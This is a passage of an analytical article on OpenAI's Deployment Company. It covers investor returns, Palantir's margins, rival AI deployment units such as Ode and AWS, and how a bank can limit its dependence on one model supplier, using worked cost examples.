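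The investors' stake in the Deployment Company gives them less reason to send it clients than the improvement in their own companies does. The Next Web argued in April that the venture gives private equity firms a financial incentive to push OpenAI's products, but a guaranteed return reduces that incentive because the investors get the minimum whether or not their companies buy anything. With the invented floor and cap above, one more client would raise the investors' return only if the Deployment Company ended up worth between about $26 billion and $42 billion, since they would get the floor below that range and the cap above it.

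At least one portfolio company is already a client. TPG told shareholders in August that the Deployment Company had begun working with Conservice, a utility management business that TPG owns. The project is meant to automate bill intake, resolve exceptions, and improve quality control. TPG's chief executive, Jon Winkelried, said the partnership was "already unlocking value" in TPG's portfolio. He gave no figures, and few could have been available after less than three months. One company out of 2,000 is too few to judge how well this channel works.

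Bill intake could be a good test of the channel. Many companies process invoices, so TPG could compare Conservice's results with those of a similar business and then reuse the system elsewhere in its portfolio. This would be harder with a problem as specialised as chip design.

Other private equity firms doubted the arrangement was worth joining. Thoma Bravo, which specialises in software companies, declined after its managing partner, Orlando Bravo, questioned the long-term profits of such ventures, a person familiar with the decision told Reuters. Bravo also noted that many of the firm's companies were already deploying AI tools. Other investors said large private equity firms could already deal directly with OpenAI and Anthropic without committing capital. OpenAI was offering investors early access to its newest models, which partly answers this objection, but that advantage ends once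 everyone else gets the models.

The guarantee can be seen as the price OpenAI pays for the distribution channel. OpenAI had raised $110 billion in February, so The Next Web reasoned that it wanted distribution more than the money. om.co's *More Magic Math from OpenAI?* (2026) is more sceptical, and describes an offer like this as what a company does when it has borrowed against a future that is slow to arrive. Both could be partly right, since OpenAI has huge expenses and also wants the clients.

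If OpenAI could have raised $4 billion at an assumed 10% a year, the other 7.5 percentage points cost it about $300 million a year, or $1.5 billion over five years. That is $750,000 for each of the 2,000 sponsored businesses. If only 200 become clients, it is $7.5 million per client, which would take 15 years to recover at a model margin of $500,000 a year. To justify that cost, the channel would have to bring in much larger clients than the one in the example, or a great many of them.

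A portfolio company's managers should also notice that their owner has an interest in the supplier. The system may still be worth buying, but the managers can ask for a competing offer, and lenders or minority shareholders may want to see one.

### Palantir's margins

The optimistic case for the Deployment Company is that its engineers' work will become reusable, so each new client will cost less to serve. Palantir is the best public test of this because it started with much the same kind of work and has published financial accounts since 2020.

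The usual measure is gross margin, the share of revenue left after the direct costs of serving customers. Palantir reported that its gross margin rose from 67% in 2019 to 80% in 2024, while revenue grew from $743 million to almost $2.9 billion. Accenture, a large consultancy, has a gross margin of about a third. Palantir's 2024 margin is typical of a software company, even though it still sends engineers to its customers.

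Palantir's 2020 prospectus also shows how the profit on a customer changes. It uses contribution margin, which subtracts direct and sales costs but not stock-based pay. In 2019 the margin was −43% on customers Palantir was still expanding with and 55% on established ones. Part of the gap comes from Palantir's definitions, because an account had to be profitable to count as established. Still, established accounts brought in more than three-quarters of Palantir's revenue, so many customers did become profitable.

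The hypothetical engagement starts much like one of Palantir's expanding accounts. Engineers who cost $1.125 million bring in a fee of $800,000, a margin of −41%. If reuse cuts their time by 40%, the margin on the fee rises to 16%, half of Accenture's. Three engineers would have to finish in about five and a half weeks to reach an 80% margin on the fee alone. Reuse on the scale OpenAI is aiming for would help, but the Deployment Company would also need higher fees or a share of the revenue from model use.

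Revenue from model use is probably less profitable than Palantir's licences. Palantir sells its own software, which costs little to provide to one more employee, whereas every use of a model requires computing power. As AI prices fall, the margin on each use may shrink, although clients may use models more.

Palantir's history also suggests that profits could take a long time. The company lost about $580 million in 2019 and made its first annual profit in 2023, twenty years after it was founded. The Deployment Company's investors have a five-year guarantee, which would run out in 2031. Palantir's accounts don't cover the years when it relied most on FDEs, so they don't show how low its margins were at the stage the Deployment Company has reached.

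OpenAI has some advantages that Palantir lacked at the same age. It had more than a million business customers when it launched the Deployment Company, and it has Palantir's example to follow. Its engineers can also use AI to write code, which should shorten each project. But OpenAI has many rivals doing the same work, while Palantir had few in its early years, so much of the saving from shorter projects may go to OpenAI's clients through lower fees.

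### Whether a services business can grow profitably

Bravo's doubt about long-term profits reflects a common objection to services businesses. A software company can double its customers without doubling its engineers, but a services company usually can't. As it grows, it also has to hire less experienced people or pay more for good ones. TPG's president, Todd Sisitsky, described a "tremendous disconnect" between the supply of forward deployed engineers and the demand for them. He meant this as a reason to invest. The shortage lets the Deployment Company charge more, but it also lets engineers ask for higher pay, so some of the benefit will go to them.

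The Deployment Company may not need high margins if it brings OpenAI enough model revenue. OpenAI could accept the $325,000 gap in the example as the cost of winning a client worth $500,000 a year. Software companies often spend more than that to win a large customer. This arrangement works for OpenAI as long as clients keep using the systems, but it helps the Deployment Company's other shareholders only if they get a share of the model revenue.

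OpenAI may have offered the guarantee to solve this problem. If most of the profit from integration goes to OpenAI, outside investors would not want ordinary shares in the company that bears the costs. A fixed minimum compensates them for the risk that OpenAI will use its control to favour itself, and the cap lets OpenAI keep most of any large gain. This is an inference from the reported terms, which OpenAI has not explained.

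Another reply is that even a low-margin business can be worth a lot in a large enough market. According to 赵, TPG is betting on a market for AI services worth hundreds of billions of dollars. At a profit margin of 20%, the Deployment Company would need revenue of $3.5 billion a year to earn $700 million. That is only 3.5% of a $100 billion market, but about 80 times the fee income estimated above for its present staff. Growing that much in five years would be extraordinary for a company that has to hire and train engineers, and acquisitions could supply only part of the growth.

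The objection is therefore strong against the Deployment Company as a separate investment but weaker against it as a way for OpenAI to sell models.

### Whether better models will do the integration

Better models might make the engineers unnecessary, and OpenAI is already selling products that do part of their job. In July it introduced Presence, which is meant to help companies build and integrate AI agents (Hale, 2026, *OpenAI's latest service wants to get your company build and get better*). A bank that can describe its loan procedure to an agent and have the agent connect the document store may not want to pay three engineers for nine months.

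TPG owns Boomi, which sells this kind of automation. Boomi's software connects companies' applications, and its AI platform builds those connections from a plain-English description. TPG said in August that more than 60% of Boomi's new customers were adopting the platform. It also said Boomi was earning over $100 million in recurring revenue that it called "AI-activated", and that it expected this to double by the end of the year. TPG did not explain how Boomi counts this revenue, and some of it may come from customers who would have bought the older product. Even so, customers evidently want to automate connections that engineers used to write.

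Writing connections is only part of an FDE's work. Even if a model had built Morgan Stanley's assistant in a day, testing it and winning the advisers' trust would still have taken at least 16 weeks. Someone also has to learn the unwritten lending rules, get two departments to agree on a definition, and decide who may approve a loan.

Models will take over some of that too. They can interview staff, draft test cases and grade thousands of answers, and an agent that works inside a bank for months could learn many of its unwritten rules. The bank still has to decide who is responsible for a bad loan, even if a model could propose a sensible answer. But it does not need OpenAI's engineers for that, and could decide with its own managers or a consultant.

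Faster building should help the Deployment Company at first. If better models cut the nine-month project by a third, the engineers would cost $750,000 instead of $1.125 million, and the $800,000 fee would cover them. Cheaper projects would also make smaller problems worth solving, including some at the portfolio companies that fall far below Jarvis's threshold. Later, rivals and the clients' own staff would have the same tools, and fees would fall. Integration revenue would then last only where the work stayed difficult.

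A client that waits a year for better models may need fewer engineers, but it loses a year of savings. In the earlier portfolio example, waiting would cost the company $2 million in net savings, more than the $800,000 fee. A client should probably not wait unless solving its problem would save little.

The trade publication Capacity asks whether the 17.5% guarantee will hold up as AI for businesses becomes more of a commodity. OpenAI would still owe the guaranteed return, but it might have to cover more of it itself. If OpenAI's own models become able to do the engineers' work, the Deployment Company could lose most of its value while OpenAI earns far more from model access. OpenAI could then easily afford to cover any shortfall in the investors' return. If a competitor's models do the work first, OpenAI would owe the same amount but have less revenue to pay it.

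## Rival suppliers and the client's dependence on OpenAI

A bank that wants engineers to rebuild its lending around AI has alternatives to OpenAI. Anthropic announced a similar venture on 4 May 2026, a week before the Deployment Company's launch, and Google, Amazon and Microsoft had announced units of forward deployed engineers by early July. The bank could also use its own staff or hire an independent systems integrator, a firm that connects and installs other companies' technology.

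| Supplier | Owner | Staff | Capital | Main clients | Choice of model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The Deployment Company | OpenAI (majority), private equity firms, consultancies | About 200 in August | Over $4bn | OpenAI's long-standing clients first, then others, including portfolio companies | OpenAI's; no public policy on rivals' |
| Ode | Anthropic, Blackstone, Hellman & Friedman, others | About 160 in August | About $1.5bn | Mid-size companies | Claude first, rivals' where necessary |
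| Microsoft Frontier Company | Microsoft | 6,000 | $2.5bn, perhaps not all new | Large companies, others through partners | Several makers', on Microsoft's platform |
| AWS Forward Deployed Engineering | Amazon | Thousands | $1bn, including credits and partner funds | Organisations past the trial stage, especially regulated ones | Several makers', on Amazon's cloud |
| Google Cloud's FDEs | Google | Hiring hundreds in May | No figure for its own team | Google Cloud customers | Mainly Google's |
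| Independent integrator | Its partners or shareholders | Varies | Varies | Anyone who can pay | Any, though partnerships may narrow it |
| Client's own team | The client | Whoever it can hire | Its own budget | Itself | Any |

The sums in the table are not directly comparable. The Deployment Company's $4 billion comes to about $20 million for each of its 200 people, because OpenAI plans to spend it on acquisitions and several years of hiring. Microsoft's $2.5 billion comes to about $417,000 for each of 6,000 people, roughly what one engineer might cost for a year.

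Microsoft published both of its figures and described the staff as "industry and engineering experts". According to Directions on Microsoft (2026), the unit is not a separate company, looks like a makeover of existing consulting teams, and includes salespeople. The $2.5 billion may be money that Microsoft had already set aside for consulting. Microsoft's own figure is more reliable than the $3.5 billion given in TechRadar's *Who really needs Forward Deployed Engineers around AI?*, an opinion article by Mahesh Kumar of the software firm Acceldata.

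### Ode and the cloud companies

Ode is the closest match to the Deployment Company, since an AI laboratory founded it with private equity firms and built it around an acquired consultancy. Hellman & Friedman (2026) announced the name on 15 July but did not disclose the venture's capital or headcount. The $1.5 billion figure for its capital comes from press reports, including one by Fortune (2026) on the day Anthropic announced the venture. *Anthropic Just Unveiled a $1.5 Billion AI Joint Venture* (Small, 2026) reports that Anthropic, Blackstone and Hellman & Friedman put in about $300 million each and Goldman Sachs $150 million, which leaves about $450 million for the other five investors.

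Ode had about 100 engineers at launch, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic and Blackstone bet the next fortune in AI is implementation*. Six weeks later Parekh, citing a *Wall Street Journal* report, put its senior engineering team at about 160. The company is hiring, but the figures may also differ because they count different people.

Ode's intended clients include community banks, regional hospitals and mid-sized manufacturers, few of which would have a problem valuable enough to meet Jarvis's threshold. One of its first projects is at Chamberlain, a Blackstone-owned maker of garage-door openers. Ode's engineers work there in groups of three on a "digital doorman" service, and Chamberlain now expects $500 million a year from that line by 2030, compared with an earlier ceiling of $160 million. The forecast is Chamberlain's own, and Blackstone also owns part of Ode.

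Amazon's unit is part of AWS, its cloud business. Quartz (2026) reports that five or six engineers will work with each client in cycles of about 45 days. Each cycle provides roughly 250 engineer-days, less than a third of what three engineers would supply in nine months. Amazon expects AI agents to make up the difference, though its promise to cut deployments "from months to days" is hard to reconcile with a 45-day cycle.

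Constellation Research's *AWS launches forward deployed engineering unit with $1 billion investment* (2026) reports that the AWS unit will charge a fixed price for an outcome instead of billing by the hour. Amazon should therefore bear the cost if the work runs late. The article also says the $1 billion covers credits and money for partners as well as engineers.

Google's best-known figure, the $750 million that Google Cloud (2026) announced in April, is even less comparable because it is a fund for consultancies and other partners. They can use it for training, prototypes and help from Google's own FDEs. In May, Google was also hiring hundreds of FDEs to work with customers, according to The Decoder's *Google is hiring hundreds of engineers to help customers adopt its AI*, but Google did not say how much it would spend on them.

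### Integrators and the client's own team

An independent integrator has no model of its own to sell, but it may have close ties to a company that does. Accenture, for example, belongs to OpenAI's partner network and is also one of Microsoft's partners for forward deployed engineering. AWS goes further and builds AWS-credentialed teams inside consulting firms, as Pinapala describes in *Introducing Forward Deployed Engineering for Partners*. A large consultancy with several such ties may be fairly neutral overall but send the bank a team that knows only one supplier's products. The bank should ask who trained that team and who helps pay for its work.

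An integrator can also lose its independence suddenly if it is sold. Fractional AI, the consultancy on which Ode is built, had been an OpenAI partner for 11 months when Ode bought it, and it ended the partnership when the deal closed. A client that had hired Fractional to build on OpenAI's models would have found its integrator working for a rival. A contract can let the client leave without penalty if the integrator is sold.

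The client's own engineers have nothing to sell and stay when the project ends. But they are hard to hire and may favour whichever model they already know. A client can also have its staff work beside the supplier's until they can take over. Amazon builds its engagements this way, with the client's engineers moving "from observers to co-builders to autonomous operators". Kumar thinks clients should judge these projects partly by how self-sufficient the work makes them, and regards a lasting need for FDEs as a sign that AI products are immature.

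### A bank that wants to change models

These choices will affect the bank in the loan-file example only later. Suppose the Deployment Company built the bank's credit-memo system, which has run on OpenAI's models for two years at $2 million a year. A rival offers a model that seems as good for $1.2 million a year, so the bank could save $800,000 a year.

How much work it takes to switch suppliers depends on how well the bank has prepared. A prepared bank owns the code and tests, can export its data definitions, and has trained its own staff to run the system. An unprepared bank has left all of this to the engineers. The hours below are invented but plausible.

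| What the bank depends on | Work needed to switch | Hours if prepared | Hours if unprepared |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI's model | Adapt the instructions, run the tests, compare both models on live cases | 1,200 | 1,200 |
| OpenAI's tools | Move the orchestration, permissions and logs | 800 | 2,400 |
| The engineers' code and evaluations | Check or rewrite connections, fixed rules and tests | 200 | 3,000 |
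| The engineers' knowledge of the bank | Find out why the system works as it does | 200 | 1,400 |
| Total | | 2,400 | 8,000 |

At $150 an hour, switching costs the prepared bank $360,000, which it recovers in about five months. The unprepared bank pays $1.2 million and needs 18 months to recover it, and the prices of both models will probably have changed by then.

The difference matters even if the bank never leaves. Suppose it plans two years ahead. Switching costs the unprepared bank $600,000 for each of those years, so OpenAI can keep its business by cutting the price from $2 million to just under $1.8 million. To keep the prepared bank, OpenAI would have to go below $1.38 million. Being prepared to leave is worth about $420,000 a year in lower prices, as long as OpenAI believes the bank might leave.

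### Dependence on the model

Even the prepared bank needs 1,200 hours to change models, because models react differently to the same instructions. A line added to stop OpenAI's model from overlooking lawsuits might make another model mention lawsuits in every memo.

The larger risk is a drop in quality. At the $20,000 per uncaught error assumed earlier, 40 additional serious errors a year would cancel the $800,000 saving. That increase would affect fewer than one in a thousand of the bank's memos, too few to detect with 300 test files. When errors are this expensive, a lower price alone is a poor reason to switch, much weaker than clear evidence that another model makes fewer errors.

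Sometimes a client is forced to switch models. The Stack recounts how an abrupt US export control order blocked Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models in June. *Alex Karp was right* (Fish, 2026) describes how Adam Fish, chief executive of the data-platform firm Ditto, moved the company off Anthropic after the US government designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk. Neither case involved OpenAI, but a bank that relies on any single laboratory faces a similar risk. It could reduce that risk by running its tests on a second supplier's model every few months, so that it has a replacement it already knows.

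OpenAI has made it easier to change cloud provider. It offered its models on Amazon's cloud in a limited preview in April (OpenAI, 2026) and says it later made them generally available there. The bank can now move its computing to Amazon and keep the same model, but this doesn't make it easier to leave OpenAI.

In the contract, the bank can refuse any exclusivity clause, keep its minimum spending low, and ask for notice before OpenAI withdraws a model. If the bank takes four months to approve a replacement, it needs at least four months' notice, and preferably six. It should check a new supplier's terms just as carefully. As of August, for example, Anthropic required business customers of its most capable models to let it keep their data for 30 days.

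### Dependence on OpenAI's tools

If the engineers built the system on Frontier, the bank's definitions of "borrower" and "total debt" are stored there, along with each agent's permissions. These took months to work out and would still apply with another company's model. The bank should require OpenAI to export them, and the logs, in a documented format that other software can read. Connections that use the open Model Context Protocol should be easier to reuse.

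Even if the bank is happy with OpenAI, it may have to replace a tool when OpenAI closes a product, as Agent Builder's users had to. A contract can require OpenAI to give notice and help with migration.

Avoiding OpenAI's tools altogether would be a mistake, because they save time. If a tool saves 1,000 hours of building and would take 800 hours to replace, the bank still saves 200 hours by using the tool, even if it is certain to leave OpenAI in two years.

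Amazon's engineers install a versioned map of the client's data and what it means, equivalent to Frontier's definitions, in the client's own AWS account. Amazon says this keeps the client self-sufficient. The client holds the definitions, but in an account with Amazon, so it needs the same right to export them.

### Dependence on the engineers' code and evaluations

Code and tests account for the largest difference between the two banks, 200 hours against 3,000. The tests matter most because an unprepared bank that can't rerun them can't compare the rival's model with its current one until its credit officers label a new set of cases. Labelling 300 files at two hours each takes 600 hours.

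In the order form, the bank should ask for ownership of the engineers' code, or at least a permanent licence to use and modify it with any model. The same clause should cover the labelled cases, the grading instructions and past results. It would also help to have the engineers store everything in the bank's own code repository from the first week, because files are much harder to obtain during a dispute.

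Fish also points out that OpenAI's agreement gives the client ownership of the model's output but does not specify whether that includes the intermediate reasoning newer models produce before they answer. Fish compares the arrangement to a consultant who answers a question and keeps the notebook. OpenAI hides the raw reasoning, partly for competitive reasons, so a bank that switches to another model can take its old memos but not the reasoning behind them.

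Fish also thinks it "entirely possible" that the laboratories train models on this reasoning, but offers no evidence. The definition does have a gap, which is easy to fix. A client can ask for a sentence that counts the reasoning as the client's content, so that the ban on training covers it even if the client never sees it.

### Dependence on what the engineers know

After months with the credit analysts, an engineer knows what the bank's status codes mean and why one branch has a different approval limit. Some of this will be in the code, but often not the reasons. If the engineer leaves without writing them down, the bank's staff may delete an odd-looking rule while switching suppliers and learn why it was needed only after a loan goes wrong.

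Amazon promises to give each client runbooks (instructions for operating the system), design documents and trained staff, so that the client keeps what Amazon's engineers learned. A client of the Deployment Company could ask for the same things, plus a short written reason for every important design decision. The client should also agree on a daily rate for help during an exit before announcing that it is leaving, since the price will be much higher if they negotiate it afterward.

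Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, has proposed a good test, which is whether a company can replace a general-purpose model without losing the "company veteran" expertise built into its systems. Microsoft would benefit if clients insisted on this, because it sells a platform that runs many makers' models. But the bank could apply the test to any supplier, and could make it a condition of the final payment. Its own staff would connect a rival's model to a copy of the system and run all the tests, without help from the engineers. The results might be worse than with OpenAI's model, but the staff would only need to show that they can make the change and measure the difference.

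### Building for models still to come

In return for this dependence, OpenAI offers the Deployment Company's close link to its research. It argued in its launch announcement that this link lets the engineers build for capabilities its models don't have yet. For example, an engineer who knew that OpenAI's next model could read long accounts whole would not need to write code to split them. If that code would have taken 600 hours at $300 an hour, the bank would save $180,000.

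This is an advantage over an integrator that learns about a model on the day of its release. But research plans change, and if the new model arrives six months late, the bank spends those months with a system that can't read long accounts. The engineers also know only OpenAI's plans. Ode's engineers may have similar knowledge of Anthropic's next model, and neither group can tell the bank which model will be better.

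BBVA's credit-risk tool improved as OpenAI's models did, which is consistent with OpenAI's argument. But any team with a good set of tests could have gained much the same improvement by installing each new model as it came out. OpenAI does not appear to have published a case in which early knowledge of a model changed a design and the client benefited.

### Whether a model's maker can give neutral advice

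The opposing argument is that an engineer paid by a model's maker can't choose freely among models. Suppose a rival's model would be worth $100,000 a year more to the bank than OpenAI's, while OpenAI earns a margin of $500,000 a year from the bank's use of its model. The bank should choose the rival's model, but OpenAI, which owns the engineer's employer, would lose five times what the bank gains. Even an honest engineer's advice may favor OpenAI, because someone who has spent years with its models will know how to fix their faults and may never have tried to fix another model's.

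Microsoft uses this argument against the laboratories. "Customers shouldn't be locked into a single model", it wrote in its announcement, and it offers models from OpenAI, Anthropic and others. Its own commercial interest is in the cloud platform that runs the models, so a Microsoft engineer may not mind which model the bank picks but is unlikely to recommend running it on Amazon's cloud. OpenAI's engineers have less reason to object to Amazon's cloud, now that Amazon sells OpenAI's models too.

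Ode's chief technology officer, Eddie Siegel, plays down the problem, saying that choosing a model matters but is "not where the majority of calories are spent". He compares it to choosing a programming language. The published cases partly support this. Morgan Stanley, for instance, spent most of its time on testing and search. But if the choice of model matters so little, the bank has less reason to hire engineers from a model's maker and could choose whichever team is best at connecting databases and writing tests.

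A bank can get a neutral answer by making this decision itself. Before signing, it could give three suppliers the same 100 old applications and let each prepare its own model. Credit officers would then grade the resulting memos without knowing which model wrote them. The test would take some staff time and wouldn't detect rare errors, but it would reveal a large difference between the models that one supplier's engineer might not mention.

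### Karp's warning

Palantir's chief executive, Alex Karp, is the best-known critic of the laboratories. On CNBC on 1 July, he said chief executives fear that they will pay for model use, get "no value", and lose their intellectual property to the laboratories. He wants companies to control their own computing, models and data. In August, NDTV reported that Karp had again criticised the laboratories, arguing that businesses risk becoming dependent on them while spending heavily for no clear return.

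Palantir would gain if clients took this advice. Axios' *The revolt against U.S. AI labs* (2026) describes Palantir as both a competitor and a partner of the labs, since it wants to be the platform through which companies use the labs' models. The Stack called the interview "extremely self-serving" and noted that Palantir had just announced a partnership with Nvidia to run Nvidia's models on clients' own systems. Some Europeans have the same worry about Palantir's proprietary software. Palantir replies that it wins contracts on merit and uses open data standards.

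Karp is right about the risk of dependence on OpenAI, as the unprepared bank's $1.2 million bill illustrates. But that bank would have much the same problem if Palantir had built its system. The claim that clients get no value is too broad, given how widely Morgan Stanley's advisers use their assistant. On intellectual property, Karp has not shown that OpenAI breaks its promise not to train on clients' data without permission.

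### How many companies use several suppliers

If most companies already used several suppliers, dependence on OpenAI would be a smaller problem. The public evidence on whether they do is mostly anecdotal. Axios reports that the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase kept its AI costs flat by using Chinese open-weight models, and that the software start-up Cursor built its latest model on one. It also reports fast growth in the use of Chinese models on OpenRouter, which gives developers access to models from many companies. But software companies can change models more easily than a bank can, and people who sign up for OpenRouter have already decided they want a choice.

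Large companies probably spread their spending across suppliers too. The Next Web counted eight of the ten largest American companies as Claude customers. If at least five of the ten pay OpenAI, which seems likely, then at least three use both. Even Blackstone, which owns part of Ode, was in talks with Google in May about giving its portfolio companies access to Google's models.

A company can have several suppliers and still depend on one of them for each important workflow. A bank might use Claude for programming, Google's models for translation and OpenAI's for credit memos. If OpenAI then doubled its price, the contracts with Anthropic and Google would help the bank negotiate, but its staff would still have to do all the work of moving the credit memos to another model. Counting suppliers in a survey wouldn't reveal this dependence. It would be more useful to ask companies how many of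 their production systems they have tested with a second model.
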